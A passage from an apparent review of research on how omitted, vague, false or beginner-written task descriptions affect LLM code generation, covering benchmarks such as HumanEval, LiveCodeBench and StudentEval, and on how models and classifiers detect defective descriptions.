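Removing one requirement lowered every model's score by 7.9 to 15.3 points on HumanEval and by 5.1 to 10.8 points on MBPP. Vague descriptions lowered scores less, especially on MBPP. LiveCodeBench scores barely changed, with the clear exception of GPT-5-mini, which fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. That drop contradicts Akli and colleagues' statement that every change on LiveCodeBench stays within 2 points.

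Vague function names account for some of the drop in HumanEval scores. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, a companion study of the same models, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) compared the fully vague prompts with versions that kept the original function name. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose by 0.6 points when only the sentences were vague, then fell by 7.3 points when the name became vague too. StarCoder2-15B lost 11.0 points from the vaguer sentences and a further 0.6 from the name. An original name like `intersperse` specifies the task more precisely than a vague one like `place_between`, and may also be a better cue for recalling a solution the model has seen before.

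How often does a model get the right program anyway? GPT-5-mini solved 96.3% of HumanEval from clean descriptions and 86.6% after the deletion. If the deletion changed nothing else, the model still produced the intended behaviour in 86.6 / 96.3, or about 90%, of the tasks it could otherwise solve. Task-by-task counts in the companion study by Akli and colleagues give nearly the same answer. The model solved 158 tasks from clean descriptions. Deletion broke 17 of them and fixed one other, so 141 of the 158, or 89%, survived. (The row of counts carries the label GPT-4o-mini, but it matches GPT-5-mini's scores.)

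This result is not a 90% success rate at guessing, because most HumanEval descriptions still had their examples, some deletions probably removed nothing that the tests check, and the model may have memorized the tasks. On the other hand, some of the failures are reasonable programs for the shortened text, since the tests still check the deleted rule. Even a 90% success rate would make errors likely in a description with several gaps. If each of ten missing requirements independently had a 90% chance of being implemented correctly, all ten would be correct only about 35% of the time.

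### Why the losses differ

Four models appear in both experiments, with clean HumanEval scores within about three points of each other, so the edits can be compared directly. The table averages the losses over CodeLlama-7B, CodeLlama-34B and the two DeepSeek-Coder models.

| Benchmark and defect | Loss in Larbi and colleagues | Loss in Akli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, omission | 19.7 points | 10.7 points |
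| HumanEval, ambiguity or vagueness | 24.4 points | 7.5 points |
| MBPP, omission | 15.0 points | 7.5 points |
| MBPP, ambiguity or vagueness | 14.6 points | 2.4 points |

The two studies use the same models and benchmarks, so the difference in their results probably comes from the edits, and the published examples support this. One HumanEval task asks for the greatest common divisor of two integers and supplies the function's first line and two worked examples. The incomplete version by Larbi and colleagues reads "Write a program that calculate the common divisor with two values". It omits the word "greatest", the function name, the types and both examples, whereas Akli and colleagues would have removed only one of these.

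The gap is widest for unclear wording because the two teams mean different things by it. Akli and colleagues replace "sort" with "arrange". Larbi and colleagues include riddles, such as a version of the case-swapping task in which letters "that normally stand tall now crouch". Their prism description is labelled ambiguous, but it hides the fact that the user wants a volume, so it has also lost a requirement.

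The two papers also seem to disagree about model size. Larbi and colleagues report that larger models are somewhat more robust, at least on HumanEval, while Akli and colleagues find no relation. Most of this disagreement arises because "robust" can mean either scoring high on damaged descriptions or losing little relative to the score on clean ones. Larger models usually score higher on damaged descriptions, but they also score higher on clean ones. In the data from Larbi and colleagues, the larger models did not keep a larger share of their clean HumanEval score when descriptions were incomplete. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B both kept 71%, the small and large DeepSeek models kept 70% and 68%, and the CodeLlama models kept 66% and 59%.

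### Examples as a second copy of the rule

Akli and colleagues attribute the small change in LiveCodeBench results to the format of its problems. A contest problem states the task in prose, lists numerical limits, specifies the input and output, and works through sample cases. These parts overlap, so a fact removed from one often remains in another.

Sample outputs can restore deleted requirements, as one LiveCodeBench problem shows. It defines a "k-avoiding" array as an array of distinct positive integers in which no two different elements add up to k, and asks for the smallest possible sum of such an array with n elements. The damaged version drops "distinct positive", so five ones would seem to be a valid answer for n = 5 and k = 4, with a sum of 5. But the sample output for that input is 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. This array skips 3 because 1 + 3 = 4, and it never repeats a number.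 A second sample, n = 2 and k = 6, has the answer 3, which rules out zero because 0 + 1 would give a smaller sum.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in HumanEval. The clean description of `intersperse` specifies inserting a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. The damaged version only specifies inserting it "into" the list, which might mean at the end. But the description still includes an example in which `[1, 2, 3]` with the number 4 becomes `[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]`, which shows where the number goes. Examples don't always make up for deleted text, because a short docstring with two ordinary examples often doesn't cover an empty list or a tie.

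In their companion study, Akli and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of the prompt. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention went to the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% went to the input-output format and the samples, which the mutations mostly left unchanged. This fits the explanation, though attention weights are only a rough guide to which parts of the prompt a model uses.

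However, the average score on LiveCodeBench changed little mainly because newly solved tasks offset most of the new failures. Of the benchmark's 1,055 tasks, omission caused each model to fail an average of 39 that it had solved from clean descriptions and to solve 29 that it had failed. On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, the averages were 24 and 5. The new failures made up 15% of the tasks solved from clean descriptions on LiveCodeBench and 20% on HumanEval, so the two benchmarks differ much less on this measure than in their score changes.

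The missing requirements seem not to have caused most of the breakage. Subtracting the study's counts for omission and vagueness from its totals leaves the counts for formatting noise, about 34 tasks broken and 30 fixed per model. Garbling a few words broke almost as many working programs as deleting a constraint. On hard problems, any change to the prompt changes which ones a model solves, and deletion adds only a little to this effect.

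GPT-5-mini, one of the two strongest models in the experiment, is again the exception. Omission broke 105 of its LiveCodeBench solutions and fixed 65, a net loss of 40. If breaking and fixing were equally likely, a gap that large would occur about twice in a thousand trials. Redundancy in a task description protects against omission on average, but it did not prevent this loss.

### Cases in which damage improved the code

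Akli and colleagues instead attribute the repairs to the removal of wording that had misled the models. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a network of roads. The right answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path through the network. Given the original description, a model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 on a sample whose answer is 11. Without the line that limits road lengths to 10⁹, it subtracted the longest path and passed. The researchers suggest that the limit and a warning about overflow in the sample had steered the model towards a shortcut that works only for star-shaped networks.

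In another problem, a traveller exchanges each country's currency for the next country's. The model worked backwards from the last country, so money gained in early exchanges could not carry over to later ones. When the description used "resources" and "entities" instead of currencies and countries, the model worked forwards and got it right. Akli and colleagues think the financial vocabulary suggested the backward order.

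They examined 54 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a deletion. They attributed 39% of these to the removal of a constraint line that had led the model to read the input the wrong way, and 35% to the removal of one that had led it to choose the wrong algorithm. In another 47 cases, 33 involving vagueness and 14 involving omission, at least two models improved and none got worse. They take this consistency as a sign that the original descriptions had systematic faults.

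Chance could produce the same pattern. Vagueness led to 411 repairs across ten models and 1,055 tasks. If these had fallen on tasks at random, about 60 tasks would have had repairs in two or more models, and the actual number was 69. For omission, the expected number was about 32 and the actual number was 27. The individual explanations may still be right, and Akli and colleagues present them as hypotheses from an exploratory study. But people can nearly always find an explanation for a changed result after the fact, and nobody has yet tested whether the supposed triggers mislead models in new problems. This evidence is too weak to justify deleting constraints from a prompt.

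### Adding detail step by step

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied how much detail prompts contained, from almost none to a very detailed description. Their method, PartialOrderEval, starts with the detailed description, which GPT-4.1 writes from the task's reference solution. They then shorten it in three ways: summarising it in 10 to 200 words, keeping a random share of its paragraphs, or removing a block of sentences. The least detailed prompt contains only the function's first line and any necessary imports. Each task has 41 prompts.

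They applied this to HumanEval and to two sets of 60 C++ tasks from ParEval, a scientific computing benchmark. Tasks in the "serial" set require ordinary code, while those in the OpenMP set require code that runs on several processor cores at once. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Description | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| Function's first line only | 28.0% | 48.3% |
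| 200-word summary | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full detail | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| Benchmark's original description | 86.6% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval the gains come early. A 50-word summary already gives 79.9% and a 100-word summary 86.0%. The OpenMP tasks keep improving up to the full description, which beats the original one by 30 points. A developer who gives up on a model because it fails a specialised task may therefore be giving up on the description. (The drop on HumanEval from 92.1% to 86.0% amounts to ten tasks, and might reflect distraction by excess text or simply luck.)

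The detail in the full descriptions covers how to solve the task as well as what the program should do, because GPT-4.1 wrote them by going through a correct solution step by step. Zi and colleagues found that longer summaries more often contained input and output specifications, edge cases and an outline of the steps. Because all of these increase together, the experiment can't separate the benefit of a complete requirement from the benefit of being given the algorithm. A user who could write the outline would already have done a good part of the programming.

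Larger models needed less detail to reach a given score, and the difference was greatest on the hard tasks. With 80% of the paragraphs, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 1.5-billion one by 16 points on HumanEval and by 34 on OpenMP. These results show that the larger model scores higher at each level of detail, but not that its score drops less when a requirement is missing.

Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, collected tasks that a model had failed ten times out of ten, showed the model the test errors, and let it try up to five more times. Each of the four models repaired its code for about 40% of these tasks, then rewrote the descriptions so that a fresh attempt might succeed. The additions that worked included the input and output format, conditions that hold before and after the function runs, examples,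 and clarifications of ambiguous wording. So in a good share of the failed tasks, the model could write the program but had lacked information. However, the test errors may have leaked expected answers into the new descriptions, which would make that share look larger than it is.

### Unstated requirements and new model versions

A model that meets an unstated requirement today may not meet it after an update. The best measurements of this come from outside code generation. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each task and wrote prompts that each stated ten of them. They then used scripts, and language models whose verdicts they had validated by hand, to check how often the output met each requirement, stated or not.

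Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on formatting requirements (70.7%), where they could follow a general convention. They did much worse on conditional requirements (22.9%), such as a weather warning that applies only to some trips. In a program, the closest counterpart to a conditional requirement is an edge case, which people tend to forget to mention.

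These correct guesses were less stable than behavior the prompt asked for. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. Changing the wording of the rest of the prompt also affected unstated requirements more than twice as much as stated ones. This hardly matters to somebody who generates a program once and tests it. A company that runs the same prompt every day, however, has an unrecorded dependency on one version of one model whenever that model happens to meet a requirement the prompt omits.

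Stating every requirement can also make models less reliable. Models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%, partly because some requirements conflicted but often for no obvious reason. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Yang and colleagues got better results by searching for the requirements that a given model needs in the prompt and leaving out those it follows anyway. In their one coding task, building websites, this raised the share of requirements met from 44.1% to 47.4% and shortened the prompt by 72%. Keeping the full list and optimising its wording did better, at 53.5%. The short prompt also relies on the model's default behaviour, which updates can change, so Yang and colleagues recommend continuing to test the omitted requirements.

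### False statements

A description can also be complete and clear but wrong. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, such as a claim that the input list is already sorted. They left the rest of the description and the tests unchanged. As a control, they added a true but irrelevant sentence to other copies of the tasks.

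This kind of falsehood is milder than a wrong statement about the output. A program that works for every list also works for sorted ones, so the intended program still fits the description. A cautious programmer could ignore the false sentence and still write a correct program. The sentence acts more like an omission, because programs that fail on unsorted lists also fit the description.

Pass@1 fell in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.2 to 16.3 points. GPT-4o-mini went from 83.2% to 70.4% on HumanEval+. Greater model size did not reduce the drop here either. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost 14.2 points on HumanEval+, compared with 7.6 for the 7B version.

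He and colleagues then tried a common remedy, generating many programs and picking the one that passes the most tests, with the model writing the tests itself. With the false sentence in the description, the program picked from 64 was still wrong 4.4 to 13.8 percentage points more often than with a clean description, even though the 64 often included a correct one. The false sentence had also skewed the tests. In the 32B model's tests for HumanEval+, 41% of the list inputs were unsorted with clean descriptions but only 22% with the false sentence, so a program that relied on sorted input was more likely to pass. The irrelevant sentence had no such effect. Writing more tests barely helped, but removing the false sentence from the test-writer's prompt reduced these wrong choices by 2.9 to 7.9 points.

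Tests based on the same description as the code can catch mistakes in the code, but they can't check whether the description matches what the user meant, so passing them is less reassuring than many people would think.

It is less clear which part of a prompt a model follows when two parts conflict. The false sentence about sorted input made models less likely to write the intended program, even though most HumanEval descriptions also contain examples. In the contradictory string-length task from Larbi and colleagues, the text required a string while an example still showed the number 0. Models passed 4% to 9% of the time on contradictory descriptions, and they should have passed more often if they followed such examples over the text. This is weak evidence that they did not favor the examples, because many of those descriptions had no useful example left. Some contradictory descriptions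 also contained a deliberately conflicting example, but Larbi and colleagues did not report results for these separately. Adding a wrong worked example or formula to correct text, and changing nothing else, would test this directly.

A function's name can also override the description. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) describes a task in which the function's name conflicted with the description and the model wrote incorrect code. Renaming the function to `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce` was enough for the model to get it right. The paper also attributes 21% of the mistakes it analysed to poor or insufficient examples, so adding examples helps prevent misreadings only if the examples are good.

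In real projects, false statements often come from people trying to help. Bug reports in SWE-bench sometimes include the user's own theory of what causes the bug, and according to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a wrong theory frequently misleads coding agents. Unlike a model that writes a single function, an agent can test the theory by running the project, but it has to question the theory first. Models often fail to do this unprompted. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on coding tasks with false hints, misleading comments or missing information, and the models pointed out the problem in 12% to 57% of cases.

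## Descriptions written by different people

The experiments so far all started with good descriptions and damaged them. Real writers start with a rough idea of what the program should do, and when they put it into words they leave out whatever they don't think to mention. Artificial damage is a good guide to real use only if it produces descriptions like the ones these writers produce. Another question is whether two people who want the same program get different ones because they describe it differently.

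Much of the evidence comes from students, because a researcher can give many of them the same problem and check the results with the same tests.

### Eighty students and 48 problems

In early 2023, 80 students from three American universities and colleges described small programming problems to Codex for *STUDENTEVAL* (Babe, Nguyen et al., 2023). The students had taken one semester of Python and no further courses. Most of the 48 problems came from introductory courses, so the students should have been able to write the programs themselves.

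For each problem, students saw only the first line of the function and a few tests with the expected outputs, so they had no written description to copy. A student wrote a description, Codex wrote code from the first line and the description, and a server ran the tests. The student could then try again or move on. Each student worked on eight problems, and together they wrote 1,749 descriptions.

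For each problem, the researchers had an expert description that led Codex to a working program. When they gave Codex just the first line and no description, it succeeded only about 5% of the time.

The students' first descriptions worked in 187 of 637 cases (29%). By their last attempts, they had solved 58% of the problems. Babe and colleagues then gave the first and last descriptions to five other models, which wrote 200 programs for each. The table shows pass@1 in percent, with the descriptions grouped by whether they had worked for the student.

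| Model | First attempt, failed | Last attempt, failed | First attempt, worked | Last attempt, worked | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.9 | 12.4 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 48.1 |
| StarChat-Alpha | 10.1 | 8.8 | 63.6 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| StarCoderBase | 7.8 | 6.7 | 65.3 | 51.7 | 30.4 |
| Replit-Code | 3.8 | 2.8 | 33.6 | 18.3 | 21.1 |
| SantaCoder | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.9 | 21.7 | 17.8 |

No model got above 13% on the descriptions that had failed, so most of those failures were not due to chance. Descriptions that had worked with Codex were less consistent. Even StarCoderBase solved only about two-thirds of the tasks from descriptions that had worked on a student's first try, and about half from those that had worked on the last try. Some of these descriptions had probably worked by chance, which is more likely when a student tries many times.

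GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of the five on HumanEval but clearly worse than the two large StarCoder models on the students' successful descriptions. A score on expert descriptions may therefore be a poor guide to which model suits beginners. (It may also just be that StarCoderBase continues a code file in much the way Codex does, and the students had adapted their writing to Codex.)

One student described a function that capitalises every other letter of each word, starting with the first letter if the word has an odd number of letters and with the second if it has an even number. Most people would understand this description, and it worked with Codex on the first try. But StarCoderBase wrote at least seven programs from it that behaved differently from one another. Babe and colleagues counted programs as different only if their outputs differed on the test inputs, so the true number may be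 higher.

The description doesn't specify whether the function should return the new text or print it, or what should happen to letters that are already capitals. A human programmer would probably make both choices without noticing.

Some of the faults in the students' descriptions resemble the artificial ones. Several students wrote "aspen" where the program had to produce "Aspen", a one-letter error that changes the task. Others asked for a function that "outputs" a value, which could mean printing or returning it. But students also had habits that the mutations don't reproduce, such as describing a function only by the results it should give. This sometimes worked for simple problems but worked poorly for nested lists and other complicated data.

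### Missing information or the wrong words

Descriptions that contained the word "return" or "list" succeeded more often, while "array" had a borderline negative association. This suggests that beginners fail because they don't know the vocabulary, though a student who knows when to write "return" may also be better at explaining everything else. In interviews after a larger run of the experiment, 46 of 120 students gave a similar explanation, guessing that the system worked by looking for keywords.

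In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated the two explanations. To test wording, they took the students' 953 first and last descriptions and marked every reference to a dozen programming concepts, such as strings, lists and loops. They then replaced all the terms for one concept and kept the rest of the text unchanged. For example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". They tried 65 substitutions, some using more technical terms and others less technical ones, and had two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model write 200 programs for each text.

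Most substitutions had little or no effect, and several of the harmful ones changed the description's meaning. Replacing "list" with "set", which is a different data type in Python, lowered scores the most. Replacing "return" with "print" or "display" also lowered scores, because the functions had to return their results. These substitutions make a description inaccurate, so the lower scores aren't evidence that models are sensitive to style.

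Lucchetti and colleagues found no reliable gain from replacing students' informal terms with standard ones. Two substitutions did raise the larger model's score overall, but one of them replaced a technical term for converting data types with the everyday word "change". The experiment changed the wording of only one concept at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when a beginner gets several terms wrong in the same sentence.

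To study the information in students' descriptions, the researchers followed 303 sequences of attempts on 33 problems. Experienced teachers listed the "clues" for each problem, the facts about the program's behaviour that a description should contain. Most problems had three to six. They recorded which clues a student's first description included, and whether each edit added a clue, deleted one, reworded or expanded one, removed detail, or left the information unchanged.

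One problem asks for the total cost of groceries with sales tax. A student explained that the program should multiply the second and third items in each entry, add the results, and multiply the sum by one plus the tax rate. That calculation is right, but in one test it gives 15.4401 instead of the expected 15.44. The student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the next program passed.

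Students' last descriptions worked 86% of the time when they contained every clue, but 40% of the time when at least one clue was missing. Some incomplete descriptions succeeded because the function's name supplied the missing fact, or because the student had written the tests' answers into the description.

Students often failed to notice what was missing. Some edited their description and got a program that failed in a way they had already seen. Students who entered such a cycle eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Three-quarters of the edits in these cycles only reworked existing clues or changed nothing of substance.

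This half of the study is observational, unlike the substitutions. Nobody removed clues at random, and a student who forgets to mention rounding may also explain the rest badly. The teachers also based their lists of clues partly on what successful descriptions contained, which creates some of the association between clues and success.

Rewording sometimes helped too. Of the edits that led to a working program, 43% added no new clue, although most of these added detail to an existing one. Lucchetti and colleagues conclude that rephrasing succeeds less than half the time, but the 43% is a share of the successful edits, so it doesn't measure how often rephrasing succeeds.

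Akli and colleagues provide the missing causal evidence. When they deleted parts of task descriptions, HumanEval scores fell by 8 to 15 points. Scores differed much more among the students' descriptions, by 46 points, but those descriptions often had no examples to make up for missing information and may have lacked several clues. Given both results, Lucchetti and colleagues are probably right that missing information is a bigger problem for beginners than vocabulary.

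A complete description can still lead to incorrect code. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a dictionary (a Python table of names and values) and included the condition "if the key is a planet". The dictionary was called `planets`, and the model translated the condition as `if key in planets`. That is true of every key, so the program added up every value in the dictionary.

### More experienced writers

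*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger run, with 120 students at the same three institutions. These students probably include the original 80, so the run isn't independent evidence. The students succeeded on 24% of their attempts and eventually solved 57% of their problems. One student needed 32 attempts for a single problem.

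The students' difficulties came partly from the model. In 86 cases, a student resubmitted the same text and got a program that behaved differently, and in 104 others, a student changed the text and got the same wrong program back. Both make it hard to learn from a failure, because the result is weak evidence of whether the last edit improved the text.

Programming experience seems to help students write better descriptions. Students who had programmed only in the introductory course wrote descriptions with an average pass@1 of 17%, measured with StarCoder, while those with other programming experience averaged 24%. In the pilot study, 19 students who had taken more than one computer science course solved 69% of their problems.

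Neither comparison is strong. The pilot was small, and the researchers corrected an ambiguous set of tests after it. The difference between 17% and 24% has a p-value of 0.02, but Nguyen and colleagues tested at least seven background factors, and with that many tests a result like this can easily arise by chance. They found one other difference, a lower average for students who were the first in their family to attend college (17% against 23%), which could also be due to chance. A gap between students with one course and students with two is also weak evidence about professional developers, whose requests to coding agents are better studied from logs.

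### Nine hundred students with a newer model

Codex was already an old model when these results came out. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming Tasks* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 900 engineering students who used GPT-4o mini in 2024, during an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. Again the students saw inputs and outputs instead of a written description, but this time they could converse with the model and correct it.

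First descriptions were still unreliable with the newer model. Three of the tasks were very simple: count the negative numbers in an array, add up the even ones, and find the position of the last zero. Yet 675 of the 920 students (73%) wrote a first prompt that failed on at least one of them. Students fixed nearly all of these failures through further conversation with the model, and 887 eventually solved all three tasks. The exercise counted towards their grade, which gave them good reason to persist.

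The researchers then took about half of the failed first prompts for each task and recorded what was missing. For counting negative numbers, 94% of these prompts didn't give the function's return type (the kind of value it produces), 90% didn't name its inputs, and 44% didn't properly explain what the function should do. For a harder task, sorting only one section of an array, 93% lacked a proper explanation. The average prompt had between three and five faults, depending on the task.

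These percentages don't show what caused the failures, because Pădurean and colleagues didn't examine the successful prompts in the same way, and those may well have left out the return type too. The tests didn't even require the names of the inputs. The number of faults in a prompt was also only weakly correlated, if at all, with the number of messages needed to fix it (correlations between −0.02 and 0.19). Some failures were trivial. One student's first prompt produced a correct program for adding up even numbers, but the model had called the function `sum_even_numbers` and the tests expected `foo`.

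Still, the study helps us judge whether artificial damage is realistic. A beginner's failed prompt usually lacks several things at once, so it resembles the heavily cut versions by Larbi and colleagues more than the single deletions by Akli and colleagues. Single deletions therefore probably understate how often a beginner's first request goes wrong. They may better represent requests from someone who knows what to write but forgets one detail.

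### The writer's language

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the students' first language made no measurable difference. Average pass@1 was 22% for those who grew up speaking only English and 20% for those who grew up with one other language. But all of them attended selective American institutions that require fluent English, so the result may not hold for people who write English with difficulty.

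Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GitHub Copilot, the same problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. The problems came from the contest sites AtCoder and LeetCode and from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of more practical tasks. Depending on the source of the problems, the gap in median accuracy between the best and worst languages was 3.6 to 6.6 points for open models and 2.7 to 15.6 points for closed ones.

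Accuracy was not always highest in English. It was usually highest in a language in which the source officially publishes its problems. One possible reason is that the models had seen those versions in training. Another is that the other versions were translations, and a translator can leave out a requirement as easily as a careless writer can.

Translating the problems into a better-performing language helped on LeetCode and BigCodeBench, but the results on AtCoder were mixed. The median change in accuracy on AtCoder after translation into English was +3.2% for open models and −5.3% for closed models. AtCoder's problems are longer and more often tell a story (74% of them, compared with 21% on LeetCode), which leaves more room for translation errors. It is therefore unclear whether translating a request first is worthwhile for a user with a strong model.

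*Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026) points out that the existing code and comments in a real project may all be in English, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the prompt's language.

### Writers simulated by a language model

Real descriptions from any two students differ in more than one of skill, wording and content. An easier approach is to have a language model take the role of the writer. Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Prompt Variability Effects On LLM Code Generation*, the June 2025 version of *Code Roulette*, the study that measured how typos change code. The comparison is in the main text of that version and in an appendix of a later one.

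The researchers defined four personas: a junior software engineer, a principal engineer with long experience in industry, an astrophysicist who programs for research, and an English teacher who has never programmed. A language model played each persona and rewrote three short requests, adding whatever details the persona would consider relevant. The requests were for a calculator ("Write code to make a calculator"), a bicycle shop's database, and a program that generates accounting reports. The researchers then gave one prompt per persona and task to ChatGPT and to Claude.

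The results differed a lot. For the calculator, ChatGPT gave the junior engineer a couple of Python classes with some tests, and the principal engineer a web application. Claude gave the English teacher a plain series of loops and conditions. For the bicycle shop's database, both engineers' descriptions produced a users table with a password field, but the teacher's and the astrophysicist's did not. When the teacher asked for "the computer to write up a set of financial reports", ChatGPT wrote no code and explained how to send it the figures.

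That last answer is a reasonable reading of the request, and it shows why these differences go beyond style. The principal engineer's prompts mentioned large datasets and cloud deployment, so they asked for a different program. The comparison holds the original request constant but lets content and wording vary together, as they do with real people. It is also small, with only 24 outputs, which the researchers judged by eye without testing whether the code was correct. Most importantly, the English teacher was simulated by a language model. Real teachers might be clearer, or vaguer in ways the model wouldn't reproduce. Paleyes and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with people.

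Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, tried to vary the style of task descriptions while keeping the content fixed. They had a DeepSeek model rewrite the HumanEval tasks as if the writer were in one of eight emotional states, such as focused, tired or frustrated, and had a certain personality and level of experience. A frustrated developer might write that they are stuck and ask for ideas, while a focused one would state what the function should compute. They produced 30 versions of each task at each of three strengths of rewriting, or 14,760 texts in all. Fourteen open models wrote 16 programs for each text.

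The main measure is called elasticity. Let S(p) be the share of programs for the original prompt p that pass, with more weight on programs to which the model gave a higher probability, and let S(v) be the same for a rewritten version v. Then, for rewriting strength d,

E(p, d) = 1 − average of |S(p) − S(v)| over all versions v at strength d.

A value of 1 means that rewriting never changes the score. The researchers average this over all tasks to get E(d) and combine the three strengths, which they label 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, into one number:

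AUC-E = (E(0.1) + 4 × E(0.2) + E(0.3)) / 9.

Ma and colleagues describe this as a scale from 0 to 1, but the weights add up to only 6/9, so a perfectly stable model would score 0.667. The actual scores range from about 0.40 to 0.65, or roughly 60% to 97% of the maximum.

On average, pass rates changed by 7.8 points with light rewriting, 8.2 with moderate and 7.8 with heavy. These are absolute changes, which count improvements and losses alike, so they don't show that a frustrated tone makes code worse. Some of the change is sampling noise. Even without rewriting, if a model solves a task half the time, its pass rate among 16 programs will differ from the true rate by about 10 points on average. Elsewhere the paper gives average changes of 20 to 24 points for the three families of models and doesn't explain why they are larger. Comparing two runs on the same original prompt would show how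 much of either set of figures comes from the rewriting.

High stability is not necessarily good, either, because a model that fails every task from every version would get a perfect score. The most stable model was the smallest, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest pass@1 (82%) and about the lowest stability. Across only 14 models, the correlation between performance and stability was −0.43, with a confidence interval from −0.88 to 0.25. Ma and colleagues note that this is not statistically significant and conclude that the two are largely separate, but with such a wide interval, a strong trade-off remains possible.

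## Whether a system can tell that a description is defective

Badly written descriptions would be much less of a problem if a code generation system could notice gaps and ask about them, as a programmer can. Researchers have mainly tried two ways of detecting defects. One is to ask a model whether anything is wrong with the description. The other is to have the model write several programs from it and check whether they behave differently.

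### Asking a model

Larbi and colleagues gave seven models 300 clean descriptions and 300 of the ones they had damaged, of which 100 were ambiguous, 100 were incomplete and 100 were contradictory. The models had to label each description as clear or unclear and name the type of defect in the damaged ones.

The researchers scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP be the number of damaged descriptions that a model flags, FN the number of damaged ones it misses, FP the number of clean ones it flags, and TN the number of clean ones it leaves alone. Then

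MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The coefficient is 1 if every label is right, about 0 if the labels are no better than chance, and −1 if every label is wrong. A model that flags nearly everything scores close to 0, however many defects it catches.

The scores ranged from −0.1 to 0.55, the highest being GPT-4's for naming the type of defect on HumanEval. The best score for telling clear descriptions from unclear ones was only 0.47, which is about what a model would get by flagging 220 of the 300 damaged descriptions and 80 of the 300 clean ones. Most models recognised contradictions best and ambiguity worst. When asked to explain the defect, they almost always gave unclear or irrelevant answers.

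Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, ran a larger test with Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench rewritten to be ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the HumanEval+ descriptions that contained a word with two meanings. But only 50.8% of its warnings were correct, which means it also flagged about 94% of the clean descriptions. Its Matthews coefficient works out to about 0.07. GPT-4 was more selective but still flagged about 64% of the clean descriptions.

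Some of these false alarms are arguably justified. Even the clean matrix task doesn't specify the order of ties, so a model that calls it ambiguous is technically right, though the warning is useless to someone who doesn't care about ties. The models also often warned of a problem without finding its cause. When the grammar of a BigCodeBench description allowed two readings, Claude 3.5 reported an ambiguity 98% of the time, but in 73% of all cases it didn't identify the ambiguous wording.

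A system that flags too many descriptions as ambiguous can produce worse code if it then rewrites them. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, asked three models to review descriptions from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and rewrite any they judged ambiguous to match the most likely reading. GPT-4o rewrote 63% of the HumanEval+ descriptions and 83% of the MBPP+ ones. Pass@1 fell for every model on both benchmarks, by up to 3 points.

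### A small classifier trained on defects

Akli and colleagues got much better results by training a model specifically to detect defective descriptions. Their classifier, SpecValidator, is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run locally. They trained and tested it on 8,766 descriptions, split about evenly between clean ones and ones with formatting noise, vagueness or an omission. The training method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new ones, which make up 0.14% of the total.

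The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. For each label, precision is the share of the system's assignments that are correct, and recall is, of the descriptions that should have the label, the share the system gives it to. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged here over the four labels.

| Classifier | F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no examples | 0.469 | 0.281 |
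| GPT-5-mini, four examples | 0.462 | 0.276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no examples | 0.518 | 0.359 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, four examples | 0.557 | 0.412 |
| Small model, only the final layer trained | 0.748 | 0.665 |
| SpecValidator | 0.804 | 0.745 |
| Small model, all weights trained | 0.788 | 0.722 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini scored highest on clean HumanEval tasks in the same study, so being good at writing code evidently doesn't make a model very good at judging descriptions.

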